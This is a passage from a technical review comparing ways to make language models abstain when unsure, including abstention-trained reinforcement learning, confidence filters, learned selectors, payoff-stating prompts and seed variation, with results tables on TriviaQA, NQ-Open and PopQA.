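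This suggested a simpler method, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then adds a filter. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, and their best filter was a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The table shows average selective risk in per cent, with each row using the coverage of the abstention-trained model named in it. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method for abstention.

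| Abstention-trained model | Its own risk | Filter on the original model | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |

Even a filter on the untrained model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. Accuracy training plus a filter had 1.5 points lower risk on average than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. That lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL had 0.3 points lower risk, so the two approaches are about equally reliable in most of these tests.

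The filter's more dependable benefit is that a developer can change its coverage by moving the threshold. TruthRL's coverage, by contrast, varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with a different reward for abstaining.

Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier was less affected because the team refitted it after training. A developer who used DPO for the accuracy step would probably need to refit the classifier too, since DPO can also distort token confidence.

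Terven and colleagues trained a different kind of filter for Qwen3-14B. As a baseline, they asked the original model whether a proposed answer was true and converted the result into a calibrated probability using 500 trivia questions. Their learned selector is a separate adapter trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which ones are correct. They also trained the model itself to abstain, using four reinforcement learning recipes. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and the reinforcement learning row shows the best-scoring recipe.

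| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the original filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage comes from the stricter threshold, where the original filter released only two of 2,000 answers. The 0.65 threshold is a fairer test because both filters answered about 40% of the questions there, and the selector still cut the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. A simpler correction fitted to the same 8,000 labels gave no improvement, so the selector had learned something new about which answers to trust.

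On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the selector scored below zero, so answering nothing would have scored higher. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for the original filter. But Terven and colleagues had fitted its probabilities on TriviaQA, and these probabilities were too high for NQ-Open's harder questions. Of the answers it released at the 0.65 threshold, 46% were marked wrong, compared with at most 35% for a calibrated filter. Strict grading explains part of the failure. A partial human review found that the exact-match rule had marked 19 of 75 NQ-Open responses wrong when they were right. With those corrections, the score was close to zero.

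Moon found the same weakness in a filter for 12 versions of small open models. When the filter was calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, it answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than a model that always abstains. When it was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was merely too cautious. Filters, much like preference pairs, therefore need some labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask.

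Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Terven and colleagues tested DPO, but their results set a standard for it. At the same coverage, a DPO model trained to abstain should have lower risk than an accuracy-trained model with a good filter. Otherwise, there is little reason to give up the filter's adjustable threshold.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

The least demanding alternative is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong answer and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the chance of being right, an answer is worth 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only if p is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence value and listed principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

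They tested three models on PopQA and made each model guess after abstaining, to see which answers it had withheld. They measured quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Averaged over the models, the prompt scored 28.7% higher than the strongest filter at the same coverage. But for GPT-5 mini, a filter on stated confidence was better, with errors in 32.3% of released answers compared with 35.5% for the prompt.

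A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a much less predictable effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%. Of the prompt's parts that were tested, the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect.

Moon's experiments suggest that small models respond to the offer of a reward more than to its size. When the prompt told them how to abstain, the models abstained about equally often at thresholds of 50% and 90%. Without that instruction, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On up to 40% of the questions, some models declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. A model that compared a fixed estimate of its own accuracy with the threshold would never do this. Larger models do better. The four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained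 more as the threshold rose, though still not enough.

Moon's external filter answered 46% of the same questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, when calibrated on questions from the same datasets.

Moon also used SFT to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the stated threshold, with examples at 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold, but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which was absent from the training data. At 75%, it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that figure to more than 93%, so the model's abstentions depended on the exact wording of the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the extra sentence had the same effect on it.

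Preference pairs could in principle teach the rule more directly. Each pair could contain the same answer and abstention, with the preferred one depending on the threshold in the prompt. None of these studies tried this.

### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because the random seed changes details such as the order of examples or the responses sampled during training. Terven and colleagues trained every method with three seeds. In one comparison, they tested whether reinforcement learning works better when the penalty in the reward changes with the threshold in the prompt than when it stays fixed.

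| Comparison, difference in TriviaQA score | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows the threshold, compared with a fixed penalty | +0.051 | +0.075 | −0.019 |
| Learned selector, compared with the original filter | +0.019 | +0.020 | +0.016 |

The first change looked like a large success with the second seed and a failure with the third, so relying on a single seed could have been misleading. The selector's gain was smaller but appeared in every run. The selector also took less time to train, about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours for reinforcement learning, although the team had to generate its training answers first.

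One possible source of the instability is how reinforcement learning uses the penalty. If every response in a group is an answer, a higher t lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels that change. The penalty therefore affects training only when the model samples an abstention. Preference pairs avoid this problem because the developer can write "I don't know" into the pair even if the model never produces it.

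DPO can still vary a lot from run to run. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) trained a model to decide when to step into a conversation because the speakers may have misunderstood each other. DPO's results varied widely over three training runs, and some runs damaged an ability the model already had. Two variants that also received an estimate of how far the speakers' beliefs had diverged were much more stable. The task is very different from answering factual questions, and the training set had only 663 examples, so the amount of variation may not carry over.

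Most of the DPO results on abstention come from a single run, which is a reason for caution. Wei and colleagues, for example, report one result for each round of iterative DPO. The collapse in the fourth round might be a general effect of repeated training, or it might not happen with another seed.
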